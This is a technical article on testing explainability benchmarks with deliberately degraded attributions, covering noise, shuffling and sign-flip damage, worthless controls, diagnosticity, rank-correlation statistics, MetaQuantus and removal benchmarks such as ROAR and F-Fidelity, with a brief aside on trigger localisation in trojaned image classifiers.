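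That makes some published tests hard to interpret. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) made six versions of each explanation, with noise proportions of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For one dataset, sensor recordings of human activities, they used proportions from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. They assume that quality falls as the proportion rises, which is reasonable, but in describing the set-up they don't specify the noise's distribution or whether it replaces the original values. Suppose the noise is similar in size to those values. If it replaces them, the first two versions differ by 0.2 in their correlation with the original explanation. If it is mixed in, they differ by only 0.03, and a benchmark that ranks them correctly deserves more credit.

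Selbæk and Hammer add noise without shrinking the reference:

damaged = reference + σ × s × z

Here s is the standard deviation of the reference's values, z is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets the amount of noise, from 0.1 to 4 in their experiments. The correlation with the reference is 1/√(1 + σ²), which gives 0.97, 0.71 and 0.24 at σ = 0.25, 1 and 4. Mixing at λ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 gives the same correlations, because dividing a mixture by 1 − λ turns it into the reference plus λ/(1 − λ) times the noise. No removal score can distinguish the two procedures, but a score that uses the sizes of the values can, since at σ = 4 the explanation with added noise has 4.1 times the spread of the original, while the corresponding mixture has 0.82 times.

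The explanations in that study are curves, one for each feature, showing the feature's effect at each of its values. Selbæk and Hammer scale the noise to each curve separately, so that it degrades small and large effects in proportion. A single noise level for all the curves would obscure the small effects and leave the large ones almost intact.

Shuffling an attribution keeps every value but puts it in the wrong place. The mean, spread, largest value and concentration stay the same, so if a score changes, it must depend on where the values are. A tester can make a graded series by shuffling a larger share of the positions each time.

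The result also depends on what the tester shuffles. Shuffling a single attribution moves credit from one feature to another. Selbæk and Hammer instead shuffle within each curve, so a new house might get the effect on price that belongs to an old one. House age would still have large effects overall, so a score that measured only which features matter most would not detect the damage.

| Procedure | Spread | Set of values | Smoothness | Zeros |
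|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing with noise of equal variance | Shrinks, then recovers | Changes | Lost | Mostly fill in |
| Replacing a proportion with matched noise | Stays the same | Changes | Lost | Some fill in |
| Adding Gaussian noise | Grows | Changes | Lost | Fill in |
| Shuffling | Stays the same | Stays the same | Lost | Move |

All four procedures turn a smooth heatmap into a speckled one. To compute a removal score, the tester then deletes scattered pixels instead of a compact patch, and the model's output may change because the picture is damaged in a different way. To keep the heatmap smooth, a tester can shift it sideways, wrapping it around at the edges, or use the heatmap of another photograph. Either replacement may still be partly right. For example, the borrowed heatmap may highlight some of the correct area if both photographs have their subject in the middle.

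Shuffling an explanation's values keeps their spread, so the resulting fall in score is a poor basis for comparing references that differ in amplitude. Selbæk and Hammer score curves by how well they reproduce the model's output, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. When they shuffled the values, the score of accumulated local effects, a method that builds each curve from small local changes in the output, fell from 0.713 to −0.741. LIME's fell only from 0.540 to −0.218. They attribute LIME's smaller fall to the scale of its curves rather than the information in them. LIME's fitting procedure shrinks its coefficients, which flattens its curves, and the sum of several flat, wrong curves is close to the average prediction.

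The order of a series can be debatable when it combines different procedures. Gaussian noise at σ = 2 leaves a correlation of 0.45 with the reference and shuffling leaves 0 on average, so the shuffled explanation is worse by correlation. But it is better by average squared distance from the reference, which is 2s² for shuffling and 4s² for noise. Selbæk and Hammer put the shuffled version last in their five-step series, but this choice does not affect their results because they compare each damaged version only with the intact one.

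### Damaging the data or the model instead

Adding noise to an explanation leaves the correct answer unchanged, but adding noise to the input and then explaining the prediction again can change it. For example, if noise changes the inputs of the six-feature model from all ones to (0.4, 1, 1, 1.3, 1, 1), the exact attribution becomes (1.6, 3, 2, 1.3, 0, 0). A good method will find this new attribution, and a good benchmark will give it full marks, as before. A tester who expected the score to fall would wrongly penalise the benchmark. The same reasoning applies to explanations in words, where a tester can add noise to the evidence that an AI agent uses to write them.

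Damaging the model has a similar weakness. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers in groups of five, each on a different four-fifths of the data. They then made worse classifiers, either by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of 5%, 10% or 30% of the layers or by training on data with 5%, 10% or 30% of the labels wrong. They expected the explanations to get worse along with the classifiers, and they used 175 networks to check whether two scores of their own would fall.

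One of these scores, mean generalizability, compares two explanations of the same image, one from a network that had the image in its training data and one from a network that did not. It uses only cases in which both networks classify the image correctly. If δ is the distance between the two explanations, then

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average δ)

The other score, relative consistency (ReCo), measures how well δ separates these cases from those in which only one network is right. Both scores fell as the damage increased, but a faithfulness score, computed from random subsets of 15% of the image, hardly changed.

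The flat faithfulness score is not a failure, because the attribution changes along with the model. If random noise changed the six-feature model's weights to (1, 3, 0, 2, 4, 0), the exact attribution would take the same values and be as faithful to the new model as the old attribution was to the old one. Fel and colleagues interpret their result the same way.

Damaging the model therefore gives a weaker guarantee, because the tester knows only that the network got worse and has to assume that the explanation did too. This assumption suits a score like MeGe, which is also meant to reflect the quality of the network, but a test that relies on it cannot validate a faithfulness score. Fel and colleagues describe passing this test as necessary but not sufficient, even for their own two scores.

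### Damage with a pattern

In real explanations, software bugs and the limits of a method usually produce patterned errors rather than independent noise at every pixel. A tester can imitate these patterned errors too.

Sign errors are one example. In regression tasks, the standard LIME software stores two copies of its coefficients, one with the signs reversed. Selbæk and Hammer found during development that reading the more obvious copy gives every local explanation the wrong signs. They now test for this on a model whose output is known to rise with one feature, so that feature's coefficient must be positive.

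A tester can make graded sign errors by reversing the signs of a randomly chosen proportion q of the values, keeping their magnitudes the same. For values centred on zero, the expected correlation with the reference is about 1 − 2q, so the explanation is worthless at q = ½. Above that, it becomes informative again, but the correlation is negative.

Whether a benchmark can detect sign errors depends on how it sorts the features. Flipping the sign of the largest value in the exact attribution gives (−4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0). Removing features in order of signed value now removes x₁ last, which raises the mean MoRF output from 1.67 to 4. Removing them in order of absolute value leaves it at 1.67. Clark and colleagues take absolute values before they score any heatmap, so sign errors would not change their scores. Fel and colleagues define distance as 1 minus the absolute rank correlation, so the distance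 between an explanation and its exact reverse is zero.

Blurring replaces each value with an average over its neighbours. The harm depends on the reference. If the six features are pixels in a row, averaging each entry of (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0) with its immediate neighbours gives (3.5, 3, 2, 1, 0.33, 0). The order is the same, so a removal score will not change. Blurring would do much more damage to the scattered single pixels of a decision-tree explanation, because it gives credit to neighbours that the tree never used. A series of increasing blur should therefore start from the size of the finest detail in the reference, not from a fixed number of pixels.

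A tester can also mix the reference with an edge map, which marks the places where the brightness of the image changes sharply. An edge map is a more demanding test than noise because it looks like an explanation. It outlines the object neatly and contains nothing about the model. It may, however, overlap with the correct explanation, since models often use the outlines of objects. If an edge map with the same variance as the reference has a correlation of ρ with it, the mixture's correlation is

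(1 − λ + λρ) / √((1 − λ)² + λ² + 2λ(1 − λ)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.87 at λ = 0.5 and never falls below 0.5. Even the most degraded explanation in such a series has some value, and a benchmark may be correct to give it a middling score.

Some attribution methods already mix the image into their results. A common one takes the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel, and multiplies it by the pixel's value. In ImageNet experiments by Fel and colleagues, multiplying by the pixel values raised MeGe from 0.40 to 0.50 and lowered ReCo from 0.20 to 0.17. They caution that MeGe rose because the image is the same for both networks, which makes their explanations more alike.

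### Worthless controls

A degradation series also needs explanations made without access to the model. The most common are a random map, a blank map and an edge map. They show what score a method can get without using any information about the model.

Random maps are usually the easiest to beat. All seven methods that Fel and colleagues tested did better than random maps on MeGe and ReCo.

A blank map affects each score differently. In a removal score, all pixels tie, so the deletion order depends on how the software breaks ties, and the software may delete the image row by row from the top. A correlation with a blank map is undefined because the map does not vary. Infidelity without the scaling factor β can still be computed. If the random change removes one of the six features, a blank attribution, which misses all the credit that features deserve, scores 5. The shuffled copy (0, 0, 4,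 3, 2, 1) scores 6.33, which is worse, because it also gives credit to features that deserve none.

Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods with four controls: a random map, the image itself with negative values set to zero, and two edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters. The Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the methods in two of their tasks when the background was smooth noise. In one, the shapes appeared at random positions and angles. In the other, both shapes appeared in every image, and the class depended on whether they had the same sign. The networks were at least 99.5% accurate on these images, so a failure to learn the tasks does not explain the methods' poor results.

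The earth mover's distance, one of the scores in this comparison, measures how far the attribution would have to be moved to cover the correct region. Clark and colleagues tried it on four idealised explanations, and the one that traced only the outline of the shape scored worst. Yet edge detectors, which presumably produce something similar, beat many real methods.

There are two reasons to treat this result with caution. Clark and colleagues warn that the shapes in the task with random positions stood out unusually strongly. Their definition of a correct explanation probably also helps the filter. A smooth background has few edges, so the filter marks little besides the shape. A faithful method should also credit the background pixels that the network uses to cancel noise, but under their definition, that is an error.

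Tests on trojaned networks, which use a different kind of planted signal, support the same conclusion. A trojaned network is trained to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the image. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) reports a test of 16 methods from the Captum library on two trojaned image classifiers. Each method was scored by the correlation between its heatmap and the area covered by the trigger, and most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

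The same researchers also compared 16 Captum methods with a blank map, this time scoring each map by its average absolute difference from a mask with 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually beat the edge detector on this measure, but all except a simple method from 2013 almost always lost to the blank map.

This sounds damning, but a little algebra makes it less so. Let T be the number of pixels in the trigger and let the attributions a lie between −1 and 1. The total difference from the mask is

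T − Σ a (inside the trigger) + Σ |a| (outside the trigger)

For a blank map this is T. Another map beats it only if its attributions inside the trigger add up to more than the absolute attributions everywhere else. If there are no negative values, more than half of the total attribution must be on the trigger. Suppose the trigger covers 2% of the image and a map puts 40% of its attribution there. That is twenty times the share expected by chance, and a person could probably use the map to find the trigger, but it still scores worse than the blank map. A map with one bright pixel on the trigger and zeros everywhere else would score better than the blank map.

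## Measuring whether the benchmark responds

Once a benchmark has scored every explanation in a degradation series, the tester has to decide whether the scores fell as they should. One way is to compare the explanations in pairs and count how often the less degraded one gets the better score. The tester can also compare the ranking by score with the known order of degradation, and check whether the scores fell by more than chance would produce.

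### Comparing two explanations at a time

Diagnosticity is the probability that a measure F gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations, u and v:

D(F) = P(F ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

A measure that picks at random has a diagnosticity of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced the idea to compare six faithfulness measures for text classifiers. They used two kinds of classifier, the language model BERT and a smaller convolutional network, on three datasets: sentences from film reviews (SST), full film reviews (IMDB) and news articles (AG). For each of the six combinations, they made 8,000 pairs of explanations:

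1. They drew a text at random from the test set.
2. They explained its classification with an attribution method, chosen at random from six variants of LIME, word omission, gradients and Integrated Gradients. This explanation is u.
3. They gave every word in the text a random number between 0 and 1. This explanation is v.
4. They scored both and counted a success if u got the strictly better score.

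The table gives the average diagnosticity over the three datasets and the average number of times the classifier has to run to score one explanation.

| Measure | What it computes | BERT | Convolutional network | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Average drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | The same drop when only those words remain (low is good) | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
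| Monotonicity | Correlation between importance and probability as words return, least important first | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Importance–output correlation | Correlation between importance and loss of probability as words disappear | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction of words to flip | Smallest share of top words whose removal changes the predicted class (low is good) | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Flip by top word | Whether removing the top word changes the predicted class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

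Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest average diagnosticity and need few runs. But a measure with high diagnosticity can still have other faults. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) points out that both measures produce out-of-distribution inputs.

The explanation u may not be the more faithful one in every pair, since an attribution method can do worse than random numbers on a particular text. Chan and colleagues prove that if a share ε of the pairs is in the wrong order, the estimate is off by at most ε. But diagnosticity also depends on how far apart the two explanations are in quality. These pairs are easy because random numbers are about as far from a good attribution as an explanation can get without being systematically wrong. A diagnosticity of 77% on them is little help in choosing between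 LIME and Integrated Gradients, which are probably much closer.

The 8% for the last measure comes almost entirely from ties, not from a strong preference for random explanations. Removing one word rarely changes the predicted class, so both explanations usually get a 0, and Chan and colleagues count a tie as a failure. Suppose that removing the top word changes the class for 10% of real attributions and 2% of random ones, independently. The real attribution then gets the better score in 9.8% of pairs and the worse score in 1.8%, and the other 88.4% are ties. Counting ties as failures gives a diagnosticity of 9.8%, counting each as half a success gives 54%, and leaving them out gives 84%. The measure rarely separates the two explanations, but when it does, it usually scores the real one higher. A tester should therefore report the share of ties next to the diagnosticity.

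*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) extended diagnosticity to explanations written in words and found that measures with a continuous score were more diagnostic than those with a yes-or-no result. Ties may also partly explain this finding.

A measure with a diagnosticity of 77% can be poor at judging single explanations and still good at comparing methods. If the difference between the scores of real and random attributions is normally distributed, 77% means that the mean difference is about 0.73 standard deviations. Averaged over ten independent texts, the real attributions would then score better about 99% of the time. Chan and colleagues name flagging individual bad explanations as one use of these measures. Someone doing that can't average over texts and would be wrong in almost a quarter of cases, even when the bad explanation is pure noise.

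### Comparing the whole order

With a full degradation series, a tester can compute Spearman's rank correlation between the order of the scores and the known order. For n explanations without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between explanation i's places in the two orders. The result is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Zheng and colleagues used six noise levels, so the denominator is 210. If the scores swap only two neighbouring levels, Σ dᵢ² is 2 and ρ is 0.943. If they swap only the intact and worthless explanations, ρ is −0.43. A random ordering has a 1 in 720 chance of being fully correct and a 6 in 720 chance of reaching at least 0.943, because five other orderings differ from the correct one by a single swap of neighbours. With only four levels, a random ordering has a 1 in 24 chance of being fully correct, so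 a single run on such a short series is weak evidence.

Swapping any two neighbours in the ranking gives the same ρ, 0.943, although some of these mistakes are worse than others. Equal steps in λ are not equal steps in quality, so ranking a mixture at λ = 0.2 above the intact explanation is a smaller error than swapping the mixtures at 0.4 and 0.6.

Removal benchmarks add a complication because they score each explanation at several removal levels, for instance after deleting 5%, 10% or 15% of the features. Zheng and colleagues report two kinds of correlation. For one, they combine the scores from all removal levels and correlate the totals with the known order. For the other, they compute a correlation at each level and average the results. The two can disagree, as in this example with three explanations:

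| Features removed | Drop in output, intact | Drop, half damaged | Drop, worthless | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 | −1 |
| Average drop | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1 |

The overall correlation is perfect, so it doesn't show the reversal at 90%. Averaging the two separate correlations gives 0, but weights the tiny differences at 90% as heavily as the large ones at 10%. It is better to publish the correlation at every level. These correlations are not independent, though, because the features deleted at one level are also missing at the next, so nineteen levels, from 5% to 95%, provide far less evidence than nineteen separate experiments.

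### Measuring how far the scores fall

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. If the six explanations score 0.8005, 0.8004, 0.8003, 0.8002, 0.8001 and 0.8000, ρ is 1, just as it would be for 0.80, 0.64, 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0. In the first case the benchmark has hardly responded, and a different random seed might change the order. Two further checks detect this.

The first check compares the gap between the intact and the worthless explanation with its sampling error. The tester subtracts one score from the other for each input and then computes

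gap ÷ (s / √n)

where the gap is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of inputs. Suppose the gap is 0.02 and s is 0.10. The ratio is 2 with 100 inputs and 20 with 10,000, although the measure is the same. A large ratio is good evidence that the measure responds at all. To see how strongly it responds, the tester should divide the gap by s alone, which gives 0.2 in both cases. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the intact explanation then gets the better score on only 58% of inputs.

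The gap also provides a scale for judging other results. If scores span only 0.02 points from intact to worthless attributions, a 0.01-point lead for one attribution method over another is half of that range. If they span 0.8 points, the same lead is negligible.

The second check finds the smallest damage that the measure detects. For each level of damage, the tester counts how often the intact explanation scores better than the damaged one. The threshold is the lowest level at which this share exceeds 50% by more than sampling error and stays above 50% at all higher levels. The threshold is best expressed as a correlation with the reference, so that others can compare it with results from series made with a different recipe.

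Selbæk and Hammer recorded how often each of six measures ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one. One measure did so in 75.7% of comparisons at σ = 0.5, where the damaged curves still have a correlation of 0.89 with the originals, and in 96.2% at σ = 2. Against shuffled curves it did so in only 34.7%, so it usually gave the shuffled explanation the better score. A threshold found with one kind of damage may therefore not hold for another, and a tester should report one for each.

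### Consistency checks from psychological testing

The statistics above all need explanations whose order is known. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) instead tests whether measures are consistent, which doesn't require a known order. Its methods come from psychological testing, where researchers study whether different examiners and different tests agree about the same person. In the paper's analogy, the person is the neural network, each attribution method is a test, and each image is an examiner.

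They trained one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. They then explained its predictions for 10,000 test images with four attribution methods and an edge detector. They scored the explanations by MoRF and LeRF removal and by a faithfulness measure that correlates each pixel's attribution with the drop in output when only that pixel changes.

Their first check was agreement across images, meaning whether a measure ranks the attribution methods in the same order on every image. They used Krippendorff's alpha:

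α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means the ranking is the same on every image, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones. Researchers often regard rankings with an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues found the highest alpha, 0.48, for MoRF, and it fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector, which MoRF consistently ranked low. For the single-pixel measure, alpha was between 0.04 and 0.18.

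They then checked whether, when one method's explanation scores well on an image, the other methods' explanations do too. The average correlation between methods ranged from 0.13 for the single-pixel measure to 0.67 for MoRF.

Finally, they compared measures that should capture the same quality. Correlations between MoRF and the single-pixel measure ranged from 0 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. Even two versions of MoRF, one replacing pixels with the dataset's average and the other with random colours, correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77. MoRF and LeRF ranked the methods in roughly opposite orders. The edge detector, which doesn't use the network, was among the best under LeRF.

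These results are for one small network from 2019, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration of what can go wrong. They are also hard to interpret without a known order of the methods. A low alpha could be correct, because the best attribution method may differ from image to image. The methods' scores could also correlate highly just because some images lose their predicted class after almost any change. A measure that ignored the explanation and recorded only how easily each image loses its class would give a correlation of 1 between all methods.

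Alpha is more informative on a degradation series. If the reference is good and the steps are large, the true order of the explanations is nearly the same on every image, so a low alpha points to a fault in the measure.

Tomsett and colleagues point out that a measure must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability is not enough. A measure that returned 0.7 for every explanation would be perfectly reliable, with the same score for every seed, image and repetition and a standard error of zero. But it would also give 0.7 to the worthless explanation, so the gap would be zero and the measure could not detect any amount of damage.

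### MetaQuantus

The stability and reactivity tests of Hedström and colleagues form a procedure called MetaQuantus. It perturbs the input or the model, never the explanation directly, and lets the attribution method produce a new explanation each time. The procedure has six steps:

1. Explain a set of test images with several attribution methods and score the explanations.
2. Make a minor change that leaves the predicted class the same. This can be noise between −0.001 and 0.001 on every pixel, or multiplying each of the network's weights by a random number very close to 1.
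3. Make a disruptive change that alters the predicted class, with noise between 0 and 1 or with multipliers that vary widely around 1.
4. Explain and score the images again after each change, and repeat this with fresh noise (five times in the main experiments).
5. Compare the new scores with the old ones to get four marks between 0 and 1.
6. Average the four marks into a single number, called meta-consistency.

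| | After a minor change | After a disruptive change |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | The p-value of a Wilcoxon test for a difference between old and new scores | 1 minus that p-value |
| Ranks | The share of methods that keep their rank, averaged over images | The share of scores that get worse |

The next table gives the meta-consistency of ten measures, averaged over the input and model tests. Pixel-flipping is MoRF removal. The local Lipschitz estimate resembles max-sensitivity but divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. The two randomisation measures are based on whether an explanation changes, one when the network's weights are randomised layer by layer and the other when a different class is explained.

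| Kind of measure | Measure | ImageNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Pixel-flipping | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Concentration | Sparseness | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Concentration | Complexity | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Overlap | Pointing game | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Overlap | Relevance mass accuracy | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Stability | Max-sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.65 |
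| Stability | Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Randomisation | Weight randomisation | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Randomisation | Different class | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Across four image datasets, the stability and randomisation measures did best on average and the concentration measures did worst. Within a category, the better measure sometimes depends on the dataset. For example, relevance mass accuracy scores higher than the pointing game on ImageNet but lower on MNIST. Hedström and colleagues also tried 12 settings of faithfulness correlation, varying how many pixels were removed and what replaced them, and found little difference in meta-consistency.

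The separate scores are more useful than their average. After a minor change to the input on ImageNet, faithfulness correlation left 34% of the attribution methods in the same rank, about what a random ranking of the three methods would give (33%). The measure's own randomness probably explains much of this instability, since it draws random subsets of pixels and, in this experiment, replaced them with random values.

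The marks based on p-values should be interpreted with care, because a p-value doesn't measure the size of a change. If the old and new scores differ only by chance, the p-value averages about 0.5, so a measure with any randomness can't be expected to score near 1. With many images, even a trivial shift produces a p-value near 0 if it is systematic. The Complexity measure got a mark of 0.009 for the stability of its scores on 1,024 MNIST images after minor input noise, although its ranking of the methods didn't change.

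The average can also rank a measure that doesn't respond above one that does. When Hedström and colleagues scrambled the weights of their MNIST network, the pointing game didn't respond. It got the maximum score for stability and zero for reactivity, like their dummy with constant scores. Its average of 0.50 was slightly higher than the 0.49 for relevance mass accuracy, which had responded a little.

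A measure can also score low on reactivity without being flawed. After the disruptive change to the weights on ImageNet, max-sensitivity got worse in only 2% of cases, but the scrambled network's explanations may have been more stable than the original network's. MetaQuantus therefore complements a degradation test. It can reveal that a measure is erratic under tiny changes, but high meta-consistency doesn't show that the measure would detect a bad explanation of an unchanged model.

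*Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) uses MetaQuantus's meta-consistency score to show that its proposed transformation makes existing measures more reliable, with the largest gain for pixel-flipping. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) criticises MetaQuantus for relying on new assumptions about how scores should behave, and instead tests stability measures in constructed cases where the true stability is known.

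### Seeds, datasets and models

The results of a degradation test can vary with the noise added to the explanation, any random choices in the measure, and the training of the model. A tester should repeat the test with several seeds for the noise and the random choices, then average the results for each input. Scoring the intact explanation with different seeds takes little extra work and shows how much the measure varies when the explanation hasn't changed. The tester has to train several networks to learn whether a result depends on training.

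More inputs from the same dataset help less than they seem to. Suppose the true gap between intact and worthless explanations varies between datasets with a standard deviation of t, and within a dataset the differences vary between inputs with a standard deviation of s. With m datasets and n inputs from each, the standard error of the average gap is

√( t²/m + s²/(m · n) )

For a claim about datasets in general, the sample size is the number of datasets. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 between datasets (t) and 0.2 between inputs within a dataset (s). The standard error is then 0.050 with either 1,000 or 10,000 inputs from one dataset, but 0.023 with 200 inputs from each of five datasets. If a benchmark has an even chance of passing on each dataset by luck, the probability that it passes on all of them is 1 in 8 for three datasets and 1 in 32 for five.

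The same caution applies to large numbers of pairs. Chan and colleagues drew their 8,000 SST pairs from 1,821 test sentences, so each sentence appears more than four times on average. Selbæk and Hammer record a comparison for every combination of dataset, model, data split and attribution method, and comparisons that share a dataset are not independent. A tester computing a confidence interval from such results should resample whole datasets rather than single comparisons.

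Spearman's formula above assumes that there are no ties, so a rule for handling them should be set before the test begins. The usual one is to give tied explanations their average rank and compute an ordinary correlation between the ranks. If all the scores are equal, the correlation is undefined. Zheng and colleagues left such entries blank for two benchmarks on sensor data for detecting boiler faults, where differently damaged explanations received the same rank. When averaging over many runs, dropping the undefined correlations would make the benchmark look more responsive than it is, because they come from the runs in which it didn't respond. Counting them as 0 and reporting how many there were avoids this.

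Results for each model and dataset should also appear before any average. In Chan and colleagues' study, comprehensiveness had a higher average diagnosticity than sufficiency for both classifiers. With BERT, it scored higher on all three datasets. With the convolutional network, it scored higher only on the news articles, by 81.7% to 78.0%, but that lead was large enough to give it the higher average. Sufficiency scored higher on both film-review datasets, though by only 0.15 points on SST.

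## How removal benchmarks rank degraded explanations

Zheng and colleagues used degradation series to compare four removal benchmarks: Fidelity, ROAR, R-Fidelity and their own F-Fidelity. All four measure the model's loss of accuracy, but they differ in how many features the evaluator deletes and in whether the model is first trained on incomplete inputs. In one experiment, three of the four tended to give better scores to noisier explanations.

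### Four ways to remove features

For plain Fidelity, the evaluator picks a number s, treats the s highest-ranked features as the explanation, and computes two scores:

Fid⁺ = average of [ C(x) − C(x without its top s features) ]

Fid⁻ = average of [ C(x) − C(only the top s features of x) ]

Here C is 1 if the model classifies the input correctly and 0 otherwise. Fid⁺ is a MoRF score and should be high, while Fid⁻ is a LeRF score and should be low. Suppose a model classifies 80% of images correctly, 30% after the top features are removed, and 75% when only those features remain. Then Fid⁺ is 0.50 and Fid⁻ is 0.05.

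Both scores can depend on out-of-distribution inputs. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from MUTAG, a dataset of molecules in which a nitro group (NO₂) makes a molecule mutagenic. The correct explanation is just two chemical bonds. To compute Fid⁻, the evaluator has to give this two-bond fragment to a network trained on whole molecules.

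ROAR ("remove and retrain") avoids this by training a new model on the incomplete inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced it for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They explain every training and test image, replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, train a network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. They repeat this for several shares of pixels, training five networks for each share. ROAR ranks an explanation higher when accuracy falls further.

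Results for random deletion show why some removal benchmarks retrain the network before measuring its accuracy. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original loss therefore came from the unfamiliar appearance of the images rather than from missing information. *GInX-Eval* (2023) adapts this method to graphs and fine-tunes the existing model instead of training a new one.

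R-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues developed for graphs, leaves the model alone and deletes fewer features. The evaluator removes a random share α of the top s features, or of the other d − s, where d is the total number of features:

RFid⁺ = average of [ C(x) − P(correct after losing a random αs of the top s features) ]

RFid⁻ = average of [ C(x) − P(correct after losing a random α(d − s) of the other features) ]

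With α = 1, these are the plain Fidelity scores. F-Fidelity combines random removal with fine-tuning and puts a limit, β, on the share of the input that the evaluator may delete:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on the training data, deleting a random selection of up to a share β of the features each time.
2. Explain each test input and note its top s features.
3. Reduce α where necessary, to α⁺ = min(α, βd/s) for the top features and α⁻ = min(α, βd/(d − s)) for the others.
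4. Delete a random share α⁺ of the top features and record whether the copy still classifies the input correctly. Restore them and do the same with a share α⁻ of the other features.
5. Repeat step 4 N times for each input and subtract the average accuracy from the copy's accuracy on complete inputs.

Zheng and colleagues set β to 0.1, α to 0.5 and N to 50. Since the deletions in step 1 don't depend on any explanation, one copy is enough for every attribution method. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) had already used a similar idea for text. It fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa with some of the words masked and reported no loss of performance on 16 datasets.

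F-Fidelity also saves time by fine-tuning only once. Comparing two attribution methods on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, took 7,378 seconds with ROAR and 4,026 with F-Fidelity. Each further method would add about 3,700 seconds with ROAR and about 550 with F-Fidelity.

At these settings, the benchmarks delete very different shares of an image under MoRF removal:

| Explanation size (s) | Fidelity and ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
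|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the image | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 45% | 10% |

The limit makes good and bad explanations harder to tell apart at large sizes. Suppose the model relies on one fifth of the image. At s = 20%, an evaluator deletes half of that region when following a correct explanation and a tenth when following a random one. At s = 90%, the shares are 11% and 10%. Averaging F-Fidelity over many random deletions makes this small difference easier to detect.

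The same effect can reveal how many features matter. As s grows, the F-Fidelity version of Fid⁺ rises because the evaluator deletes more of the important features, then eventually falls because the deletions spread to unimportant ones. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the score falls once s exceeds both the number of important features and the point where the limit takes effect. They found roughly this pattern with coloured digits that covered between 10% and 25% of the image. The proof assumes that the explanation already ranks the features correctly, so it can't be relied on when the ranking is in doubt.

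### Results on images

The image experiments used CIFAR-100, which has 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. The models were ResNets, a common kind of convolutional network. The reference explanations came from SmoothGrad Squared, which adds noise to the image several times and averages the squared gradients, and GradCAM, which produces smooth maps because it uses later layers of the network, where the resolution is low. A further experiment on CIFAR-100 used LayerCAM, a method related to GradCAM, for the reference.

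The researchers scored all six versions of each explanation, from intact to pure noise, at removal levels from 5% to 95%. They computed the rank correlation between the scores and the noise level. The ideal correlation is −1 under MoRF, where scores should fall as noise rises, and +1 under LeRF, where lower scores are better. The table gives the MoRF correlations for scores combined across all removal levels.

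| Dataset and reference | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | +0.81 | +0.99 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | +0.77 | +0.98 | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | −0.97 | +0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR's +0.99 means that it almost always gave the noisier of two explanations the better score. The standard deviation of 0.02 is about what one would expect if four runs in five exactly reversed the correct order and the rest reversed it except for one adjacent pair. Someone using ROAR to choose among these six explanations would usually have picked pure noise.

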